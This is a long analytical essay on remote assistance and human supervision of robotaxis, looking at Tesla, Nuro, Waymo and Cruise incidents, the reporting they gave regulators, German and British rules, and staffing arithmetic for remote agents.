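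The public did not know this because Tesla had asked the US regulator to redact its crash descriptions as confidential business information, while Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro published theirs. Tesla released its robotaxi descriptions in May 2026, and they seem to change the explanation of at least one crash. In March, Electrek had reported that a robotaxi hit a fixed object at 9 mph in January with the automated system engaged. This seems to be the crash into the barricade, in which a remote operator was driving, so outsiders may have blamed the software for a person's mistake.

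The descriptions are still not enough to judge how risky remote driving is, because Tesla has not published how many times operators drove. Five crashes would be alarming for a last resort used in 500 sessions, but much less so in 50,000. The number of sessions is also needed to judge whether Tesla's "rare cases" are rare and how much the service depends on people. Futurism reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Wired that companies hide these figures because they would show "how not-capable these systems really are".

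Companies have one reasonable objection: they define interventions differently. May Mobility's count in Arlington included routine stops for passengers, so the total alone could mislead. A common definition would solve that problem, and Tesla could give the figures to a regulator in confidence. Steakley offered in the letter to discuss other ways of addressing Markey's concerns "through the appropriate channels". All seven companies, including Tesla, refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

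### How California separates the steps

Texas let Tesla carry passengers in driverless cars under a permit for ride-hailing companies, according to January news reports reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Tesla sort of removes safety monitors from its robotaxis*. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Tesla has no driverless permit there, so people drive the cars in its San Francisco Bay Area service.

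*Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Nuro, which develops automated driving systems, has been moving through the California stages with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. Nuro began testing Lucid Gravity cars in December 2025, always with a safety operator in the driver's seat. It received a permit for driverless testing in May 2026 and also ran driverless tests on a closed course in Las Vegas, including encounters with pedestrians. On 24 November the companies announced that they had begun testing without a safety driver on public roads in four Bay Area cities. Uber employees will ride next, and the companies plan to admit the public in early 2027, a few months later than they first intended.

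| | Tesla in Austin | Nuro, Uber and Lucid in the Bay Area |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor during early operation | Monitor in the passenger seat | Safety operator in the driver's seat |
| Time until the first cars without one | About 7 months | About 11 months |
| First riders without a supervisor on board | Customers | Uber employees (planned) |
| How the public learned of the change | Posts on X | A state permit, then a company announcement |

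Tesla also removed its supervisors gradually, and its wait was not dramatically shorter. The larger differences are who was exposed to the first unsupervised cars and who had to agree beforehand. Nuro needed California's approval for driverless testing, which came about six months before its announcement. In Austin, outsiders had to work out from videos and a tracking site how far the removal of supervisors had gone.

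During Nuro's supervised phase, an operator behind the wheel could correct the car's steering, and this gave Nuro a record of what a person would have done instead. Tesla's monitors, who sat in the passenger seat, could not provide either. Still, neither a permit nor a company's own closed-course tests prove that a car is safe without a driver.

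## Remote assistance in Waymo's robotaxi service

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs the leading robotaxi service in the United States. Its driverless cars have no employee on board. When a car encounters a confusing situation, it can request advice from a remote worker, but nobody watches it the rest of the time.

### Google's trial with its own employees

Google started out with a different plan. In autumn 2012 it lent Lexus test cars to employees from outside the project for the freeway part of their commute. The volunteers drove to the freeway themselves, settled into a lane and switched on the automation. According to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), they signed forms promising to pay attention all the time, and they knew a camera was filming them.

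The volunteers found their commute less tiring, but they did not keep their promise. One turned round at 65 mph (105 km/h) to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged. In one study it looked at, some participants took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and regain control, and a car at 65 mph travels almost 500 metres in that time. Google decided to build cars that never need a driver to intervene, partly because it wanted to carry people who cannot drive.

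Google published this account to explain a strategy it had already chosen, and it gave no figures for how many volunteers there were or how often they looked away. The account is still credible because the later month-long studies of Volvo and Tesla drivers found much the same thing. It also suggests that a signed promise and a camera do little by themselves to keep drivers attentive, yet Uber was relying on a phone ban and a camera in Tempe more than five years later.

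### From the car's question to the agent's answer

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver, so the company needed another way to deal with scenes that the software cannot interpret. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains how its remote assistance works. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of global operations, added details in a letter to Senator Markey on 17 February 2026.

When a Waymo car approaches roadworks with cones in an unusual pattern, its software sends a request for remote assistance if more context might help, even when it could confidently proceed without it. Waymo's system passes the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D model of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose.

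Agents usually answer a question, such as which lane traffic cones have closed. They can also tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. Other requests are much simpler, such as to check whether the cabin is clean.

The car then compares the advice with what its sensors detect and can follow, delay or reject it. McNamara points to a video in which the car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the car proceeds, the agent returns to a pool and waits for a request from any other vehicle. If the car remains stuck, roadside staff may have to drive it away.

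The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the agent's thinking time. The car keeps driving or waiting under its own control throughout, and it usually resolves the issue before the agent answers. McNamara writes that the requests are not meant to help the car avoid collisions in real time.

Waymo's agents cannot steer or brake a car remotely, whereas Tesla's sometimes can. Waymo's closest equivalent is a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move from a high-speed lane onto the shoulder at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

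### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Roughly half of the agents work in two cities in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The entire Event Response Team works in the United States. Its senior agents respond to collisions, talk to police and riders, and arrange towing.

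3,000 vehicles / 70 agents ≈ 43 vehicles per agent

The ratio does not mean that each agent looks after 43 cars, although Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the agents as "overseeing" the robotaxis. Some of the fleet is also always parked or charging. The ratio has probably changed since then. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to 4,488 driverless vehicles by November, which would mean 64 per agent if Waymo had hired no more agents.

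Seventy remote assistance agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week. Waymo's cars provided over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week, or about 34 rides and 340 miles per agent-hour.

If an average request took 30 seconds and the agents did nothing else, each could answer 120 an hour, or about 3.5 per ride. The staffing figures are also compatible with agents answering one request every 50 rides and spending most of their shifts waiting, in which case the service would depend on people far less.

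Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, so it knows the real figure, but McNamara declined to give it to Markey. The letter also omits the share of requests that change a car's plan, the incidents in which an agent played a part, and Waymo's internal limits on vehicles per agent.

McNamara gives two reasons for withholding the number of requests that are hard to reconcile. The first is that the raw number is "not material" to understanding how the automated system performs, since the car resolves most requests by itself. The second is that the number would give competitors deep insights into Waymo's engineering progress. If competitors could learn that much from it, regulators could too. McNamara's point about requests that go unanswered is fair, but Waymo could address it by publishing the number of answers that its cars used.

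An average would not be enough to judge staffing either, because many cars may request help at once, as they did during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. After the power cut, Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, warned that poor queue management can make delays longer than the shortage of agents alone would.

### When the advice is wrong

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey identified Waymo as the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas. It is also the only one where a substantial share of remote staff have no US driving licence. Waymo requires its agents in the Philippines to hold a local licence and trains them on US road rules.

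Another objection in the report is the slower connection from overseas. The median one-way delay is about 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 from American centres. The extra tenth of a second would matter in remote driving, but it matters little for advice that takes seconds to arrive. At 30 mph (48 km/h), a car travels 1.3 metres in that time and 67 metres in the five seconds an agent might need to study the scene.

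A more serious criticism is that the car may follow wrong advice. All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his staff cite an NTSB investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

The car's ability to reject advice protects people least when an agent wrongly answers a question of fact that the car cannot settle by itself. If an agent proposes a path that crosses a cyclist's, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. But when a car asks about a bus's stop sign, its software may be unable to interpret the sign, which would leave it little to check the answer against.

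The safety researcher Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an agent who tells the car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, even if the car remains "in charge". In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman also accuses the industry of using the language of assistance to dodge accountability for removing safety drivers too early.

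The newsletter Changing Lanes compares the agents to air traffic controllers instead, and notes that Waymo had described their work publicly since 2024. The comparison is too generous, because controllers follow the aircraft in their sector continuously while Waymo's agents wait for a request. Koopman is right that an agent's factual answer can decide what the car does, but this doesn't show that Waymo removed its safety drivers too early. That depends on how often the cars crash without them.

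Waymo (2025) also reports that an outside auditor, the German testing company TÜV SÜD, spent several days at a remote assistance site and confirmed that the programme follows the industry's best practice. The audit is reasonable evidence that the training and procedures exist and that staff use them, but it gives no error rate for the agents' answers and came before the NTSB's finding about the school bus.

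Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the whole industry's remote operations and announced a bill on staff location, qualifications, delays and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). NHTSA has since opened a narrower inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo cars. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA is investigating whether a late-2025 software update failed to stop the cars from illegally passing school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

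### Fewer injury crashes with nobody watching

Waymo says its robotaxis have 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes and 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the first figure covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026.

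Waymo's safety researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, described the method in a 2025 paper on the first 56.7 million miles. They counted Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports companies must file with NHTSA, and estimated the human crash rate from police records for the same cities. They adjusted the human rate upward because NHTSA estimates that about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

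This is a much fairer comparison than Tesla's because it matches both crash type and location. The correction for unreported crashes is debatable, but the result doesn't depend on it. If the 82 per cent figure includes the same correction, removing it would still leave a reduction of about 74 per cent.

The dataset is large, but independent checks on it are limited. The insurer Swiss Re found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers over 25.3 million miles. Insurance claims are a useful second source because people outside Waymo file them, but Waymo employees co-wrote the study. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports, from the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars. This analysis supports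 the trend but doesn't test the comparison with human drivers.

Even allowing for these doubts, Waymo's record is strong evidence against one argument for compulsory supervision, that driverless cars will injure more people than human drivers do unless somebody watches each car. Waymo's cars have injured far fewer people than human drivers on the streets where they run, and nobody was watching them live. A watcher might still prevent some of the remaining crashes, but would need to stay alert through very long periods in which nothing goes wrong.

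Like Tesla's crash rates, Waymo's include the effect of human help, which comes from remote agents, the crews who retrieve cars and the managers who decide where the cars may drive, so they do not show that the service could operate without people. They also come from one company and are very little evidence of how safe a competitor would be after removing its safety drivers. The human benchmark in the 2025 paper covers surface streets, so the comparison does not extend to freeway rides, which Waymo opened to the public only in November 2025.

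### Cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that construction crews had closed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, lists 13 such events in April and May. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then reported three more cars in November.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Entries into closed lanes |
|---|---|---|
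| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 |
| 5 November | Route 101 near Burlingame | 3 |

In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp-closure signs, and in the Bay Area they drove between the cones marking the closure. Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

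One passenger, Elliot Slade, described such a drive in May in CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*. The car accelerated down the construction lane for roughly 20 seconds, with police in the distance. At the 70 mph (113 km/h) Slade recalled, it would have covered more than 600 metres. Slade said "no one was picking up," and a Waymo representative spoke to the couple only after the car had left the freeway and pulled over.

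SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) reports that another of Slade's videos shows a remote operator taking over before the incident. Waymo says its agents cannot take over a car, so the video may show an ordinary request for advice. If so, the car went wrong even though an agent had looked at the scene shortly beforehand. Waymo has not published the record of that session.

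Waymo said at the time that its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. That makes about 380,000 times over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, or one listed entry for every 29,000. But the total presumably includes many roadworks on city streets, and the number of closed freeway lanes the cars handled correctly is unknown.

The entries were also clustered, with 15 of the 16 on three dates. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, whereas a human driver may well correctly read a closure that the previous driver misread. Having a person watch a single car would have been a poor defence against this, since each car would have needed its own alert watcher. Someone who learned of the first entry and could immediately bar the whole fleet from that road might have prevented most of the others.

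Waymo paused freeway rides in May, updated the software in June and resumed the rides later that month. It also made changes to identify planned closures better and to allow more remote assistance once a car is inside a construction zone. The added assistance cannot prevent a car from entering a closure it has failed to recognise, because nothing prompts the car to request help before it drives in.

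The November entries happened despite these measures. The next day, 6 November, highway patrol officers were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris when a Waymo car tried to get past them. Officers blocked it with their vehicles until it stayed back, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, and the patrol had no contact with Waymo about the incident. In the Delft framework's terms, the car did not track the officers' reasons until they physically blocked it.

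California's new rules also require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and let officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. These powers suit a street closed for a fire better than a fast-moving car, which at 70 mph travels more than 900 metres in the 30 seconds allowed for answering a call.

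The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety", including the safety of construction workers. Waymo replied that the construction-zone events had caused no injuries or collisions, and suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. It continues to test on freeways, but has gone back to having a specialist behind the wheel as a safety driver.

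Waymo's reply and the DMV's finding can both be true. A car that speeds past a road crew without touching anyone does not add to the injury statistics, but it exposes the crew to a danger they closed the lane to avoid. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV did not require a person to watch each car.

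On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One was for the closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recalls. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had obeyed the officer at first, but then something briefly blocked the officer from view.

### German and British rules for remote staff

Germany and Britain both allow driverless cars, and neither requires anyone to watch each car continuously. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires "technical supervision" by a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres for it. If a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must first bring itself to a safe state, then propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The car must still refuse any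 manoeuvre that would endanger people.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further in excluding live supervision. It defines a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. If a company had staff watching every car, ready to stop it, the cars would therefore not legally be self-driving. For journeys with no user-in-charge, the Act provides for a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. Regulations will set many of the operator's duties, and the government has planned to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

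| | German technical supervision | British licensed operator | Waymo in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous watching | Not required | Incompatible with the definition of autonomous travel | None |
| What prompts a person to act | Mainly signals from the vehicle | Any problem during the journey | Mainly requests and collision alerts from the vehicle |
| Remote power to stop a moving car | Required at all times | For regulations and licence conditions | McNamara describes none |
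| Staff qualifications | Engineering degree or technician's certificate, driving licence, training | For regulations and licence conditions | Driving licence, clean record, Waymo's own tests |
| Records of human help | Vehicle stores the number and times of approved manoeuvres | Withholding safety information from the regulator can be an offence | Waymo logs every interaction but keeps the totals secret |

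Waymo's procedure is close to the German one, and in both the car can refuse input from a remote human. Waymo's staffing would probably not meet German rules, because a 2022 ordinance requires technical supervisors to have an engineering or comparable technical qualification, which Waymo's agents do not need. Waymo would also need to show that a supervisor can deactivate a car at any moment.

Better-qualified supervisors might not have kept the cars out of the closed lanes, though. A supervisor in Germany has to act when the vehicle signals a problem, but a car that has failed to recognise a closure may send no signal. The supervisor can also stop the car at any time, but may see no reason to do so without a signal.

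The British duty to detect problems may be more demanding. An operator could hardly meet it by waiting for cars to request help, because a car may not detect its own mistake. The operator would need other sources, such as notices of planned closures, calls from passengers and police, and an alarm when several cars behave oddly in the same place. Waymo began to improve its use of closure information after the spring incidents, but whether its arrangements would satisfy a British regulator depends on how quickly regulations and licence conditions will require an operator to detect a problem.

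German law would also give regulators access to part of the figure that Waymo withheld from Markey. The vehicle's keeper must store the number and times of approved manoeuvres and the commands sent to the vehicle from outside, and must give the data to the Federal Motor Transport Authority on request. The authority could then calculate how often a fleet needs a person's approval to continue, even if the public never saw the result.

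## Two failures of remote support in San Francisco

Remote assistance depends on the car asking for help before it does something dangerous, and on someone being free to answer. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street because it moved without waiting for advice. In December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked junctions in the same city because the advice they were waiting for came too slowly.

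### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

The fullest accounts of the crash are reports by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent, both commissioned and released by Cruise (2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges their timelines. Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators, and Stanford CIS notes that Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible, so their damaging findings are more credible than their excuses.

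At about 9:29 pm, a Cruise car with nobody on board and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a green light. A woman was crossing the street on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

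| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph (35 km/h) |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at about 19 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within about 5 | Remote staff connect |
| 5.8 | The system detects a wheel problem and begins to stop the car |
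| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

The car moved off because its software misclassified the collision. The woman was so close to the bumper that the car's laser sensors could barely detect her, and the software registered the collision as a side impact. For side impacts, Cruise had programmed a minimal risk manoeuvre that moved the car to the outermost lane, instead of an emergency stop. Pulling over is often safer than stopping in traffic, but not when a person is under the car. Although the car was already in the outermost lane, an error in its map led the software to reject the position.

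Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but would not have driven on without checking. Koopman is more critical of what happened before the impact. The car sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was walking across its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. By Exponent's calculation, it could have avoided hitting her by braking the moment she landed in front of it.

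### Why remote staff could not have prevented the dragging

The car stood still for a twentieth of a second. A person needs about 1.5 seconds to react, so nobody could have stopped it from setting off again, even with live video and a finger on a stop button.

Cruise's remote staff were contractors in Arizona who did not watch the car continuously. They received a three-second video of the collision and connected to the car within about five seconds. If one of them had immediately understood that the woman was underneath and had been able to stop the car, the command would have arrived 6.8 seconds after the impact, allowing 1.5 seconds for reaction and 0.3 seconds for transmission. The car had begun to stop by itself a second earlier.

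Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation never established exactly what these contractors saw. One later told a Cruise employee about seeing the woman "flung onto hood" and hearing bumps, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. But Luu's notes on the legal report include a message in which Cruise's chief operating officer wrote that the car had moved before remote staff connected. In either case, they connected too late to prevent the dragging.

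A remote agent with a stop button might have shortened the dragging if it had lasted longer. The car stopped after 20 feet only because the woman's legs made one wheel spin, which the system treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). At its top speed of 7.7 mph, that would have taken about nine seconds, long enough for an agent to intervene.

Koopman argues that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early and that a safety driver on board could have prevented the dragging. This is plausible, because 4.7 seconds passed between the Nissan's impact and the Cruise car moving off. An attentive driver would probably have had a foot on the brake by then, and would have felt the car run over something.

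Cruise could also have prevented the dragging without a safety driver, by programming the car to stay still after any collision until a person had looked at the scene. Koopman recommends a brief wait of this kind, and suggests that Cruise may have chosen otherwise because it was under heavy criticism for blocking traffic. That August, a long line of stalled Cruise cars had clogged streets in the North Beach district. A car that clears the lane quickly doesn't block traffic, but it leaves remote staff no time to help.

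### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise had information about the dragging within minutes, but it was slow to reach the people who dealt with regulators. At 9:49 pm Cruise's incident team rated the crash as minor. A contractor who arrived at the scene half an hour later photographed a trail of blood showing that the car had moved after the impact. The team raised its rating to the most serious category at 11:31 pm, and at 3:45 am an engineer who had examined data from the remote centre told colleagues that the car had driven on. Cruise did not interview its remote staff until 10 October. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had done so.

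More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met with regulators on 3 October. The table combines Quinn Emanuel's findings and Luu's timeline with the filing dates in NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

| Date in 2023 | Audience | What Cruise disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October, from the early morning | Journalists | A video that ended at the impact, and a statement that the car had stopped immediately |
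| 3 October, 10:30 am | NHTSA | A video that kept freezing; no mention of the dragging |
| 3 October, 11:30 am | California DMV | The full video over a poor connection, according to Cruise; only part of it, according to the DMV |
| 3 October, 1:40 pm | NHTSA | The full video |
| 3 October, 2:37 pm | NHTSA | A written report that omitted the dragging |
| 3 October, 3:30 pm | City police, fire and transport agencies | The full video, followed by questions about the dragging |
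| 11 October | NHTSA | A second written report that omitted the dragging |
| 3 November | NHTSA | The first written report that described it |

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to deceive its regulators. Staff had planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", and NHTSA did receive the file that afternoon. But notes from their preparatory meeting describe the car's second movement as the "biggest issue candidly", and any of the staff could have described the dragging in one sentence when the video froze. Cruise's dealings with the press are harder to excuse, because staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, even after senior members of the communications team knew it had not.

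The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to report regularly on its operations, software updates and traffic violations.

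That November, Cruise also admitted to filing a false report, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms of the deal within three years. *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, attributes the end of Cruise's service to the loss of its permit. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

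Both fines were for what Cruise left out of its reports, not for designing a car that could move off a twentieth of a second after hitting someone, although that decision did more harm to the woman. Still, prosecutors held the company responsible, whereas after the Tempe crash they charged only the safety driver.

The case also shows how tracing, the requirement that one person understands the system and accepts responsibility for it, can fail in a large company. The executives had to answer for the car, but nobody had asked the contractors what they saw. The contractors had evidence of what the car had done and played no part in explaining it to regulators. Cruise had the video, the sensor data and more than 100 photographs by the next morning, so better recording would not have solved this problem.

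### Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars may still occasionally request confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to go.

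Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. The checks had worked during smaller power cuts, but this time many cars reached dark signals at once and the requests piled up. Cars waited at junctions for answers, which added to the congestion.

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says in its summary of a city hearing in March 2026 that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. This figure probably counts stops rather than cars, because the whole Bay Area fleet has just over 800 cars, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, describes almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or more.

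Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop happened at a dark signal, successful crossings outnumbered long stops by more than four to one. But Waymo has not published how many of those crossings needed an agent's confirmation, so the total does not show how well the cars would have managed without agents.

One resident told Fortune (2025) that five stalled Waymos were crowding the junction outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them. According to SFCTA, stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

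City staff who tried to get the cars moved had to wait in a separate queue. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. According to GSMinfo's summary, dispatchers called the company 31 times, for a total of almost three hours. Even when firefighters get through, a remote operator sometimes cannot move the car. Waymo's crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and first responders had to move two more themselves.

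Waymo announced a little after 7 pm that it had suspended the service, according to Mission Local (2025), and its cars were back on the road on Sunday afternoon. Waymo said it paused because officials had urged residents to stay off the streets, but according to GSMinfo's summary, the mayor wrote to Waymo's co-chief executive and demanded a halt. The mayor may therefore have had more control over the fleet that evening than the agents had, because he could have all the cars taken off the road while they had to handle one request at a time.

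### How 70 agents can suddenly be too few

A hypothetical example shows how quickly such a backlog can develop. It uses the roughly 70 agents and 3,000 cars that Waymo reported in early 2026, but the request rates and answering times are invented. Suppose each car asks one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. The average number of busy agents is:

3,000 requests an hour × 30 seconds / 3,600 = 25

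That leaves 45 agents free. Now suppose the lights go out in one city and 1,000 cars there start asking six times an hour, while the other 2,000 carry on as before:

(2,000 × 1 + 1,000 × 6) × 30 / 3,600 ≈ 67

If the affected cars ask seven times an hour instead, the work requires more agents than there are:

(2,000 × 1 + 1,000 × 7) × 30 / 3,600 = 75

| Questions an hour from each of the 1,000 cars | All requests an hour | Agents needed | Wait for an agent |
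|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 25 | Practically none |
| 6 | 8,000 | 67 | About 5 seconds on average |
| 7 | 9,000 | 75 | More than 4 minutes after an hour, and still growing |

The 5-second figure comes from the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random. The agents have almost no spare capacity at this point, although a manager watching the average wait might not worry about 5 seconds. If each answer took 32 seconds instead of 30, the agents could no longer keep up. Answers could easily take longer in a power cut, because an agent has to judge a crowded junction where drivers are not taking turns properly.

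If each car asks seven questions an hour, 9,000 requests arrive every hour, but 70 agents can answer only 8,400. The backlog grows by 600 an hour for as long as requests keep coming at that rate. It would eventually level off, because cars stuck at one junction cannot reach the next and ask about it, but by then they would be blocking the streets.

Requests during a power cut are also less evenly spread over time than the formula assumes. If 800 cars sent requests at the same moment and all 70 agents were free, the last car would wait about five and a half minutes.

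One agent for every 43 cars can therefore be enough on an ordinary day but far too few in a power cut. Sharing agents across a fleet works well when cars run into trouble at different times, because an agent who is not needed in Phoenix can help in Los Angeles. It works much less well when hundreds of cars have the same problem at once. Human drivers also slow down at dark signals, but every car has its own driver, so nobody has to queue for a decision.

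### Fewer questions or more agents

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of questions. It updated the software to give cars information about power cuts, so they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". At the March hearing, its representatives said the company had also improved staffing for major incidents, trained hotline staff better and begun to prioritise urgent problems.

Reducing the number of questions makes sense. If the 1,000 cars in the example met a dark signal every three minutes and sent a question each time, Waymo would need about 183 agents, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Extra staff would also need time to log on after a sudden outage.

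But removing a check adds risk if the check was catching mistakes. Cruise's car also acted decisively, but it had misinterpreted what had happened. Waymo could reduce this risk by keeping the confirmation for junctions where the car is unsure about a pedestrian or another vehicle, and dropping it where the dark signal is the only unusual feature. To judge whether the new software strikes the right balance, a regulator would need to know how often agents had told a car not to go.

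Waymo's representatives declined to tell city supervisors how long stalled cars had blocked traffic, how many staff the company had added for emergencies, or when it would have more capacity. A product manager told them that the agents' location "had no implications" for the outage. This is probably right, since a shortage of agents causes the same queue wherever they work.

Missy Cummings told Reuters that the federal government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Koopman wanted regulators to demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. Such proof would be more useful than a fixed staffing ratio, because an earthquake could also knock out the mobile network, and then agents couldn't answer, however many there were. A company could test its remote support by simulating a surge of requests from an entire city, with some connections cut, and measuring how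 many cars still get out of the way.

San Francisco had another stoppage on 4 July 2026, when Waymos got stuck in holiday gridlock, according to *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026). *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how some ran out of battery while idling and blocked traffic for hours. The cars again had the same problem at the same time, but more remote agents could not have recharged them. A car with a flat battery usually needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same traffic.

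## What trial data can and cannot show about deployment

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used to learn about stranded robotaxis only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing. Companies had to report crashes and, during testing, switches to manual driving, but not driverless cars that stayed stopped in a traffic lane until someone retrieved them.

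Reporting rules determine which events appear in public records of automated driving, and most of these rules define events by what happened to the vehicle. Anyone using the records to judge human supervision has to work out what they omit about the person supervising.

### California's disengagement reports and their replacement

Until 2026, companies testing in California reported their automated miles and disengagements every year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a switch to manual driving that followed a detected failure of the technology, or that occurred when safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Each company judged whether safety had required the takeover, so one company could report a driver's cautious tap on the brake while another left out a similar event.

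The earliest reports included some evidence about human performance, because companies had to state how long test drivers took to regain control after an alert. Vinayak Dixit and colleagues analysed these times in 2016 and found an average of 0.83 seconds, with slower reactions as automated mileage grew. Later forms omitted this item. The item had never covered the harder case, in which the car gives no alert and the driver has to notice the problem.

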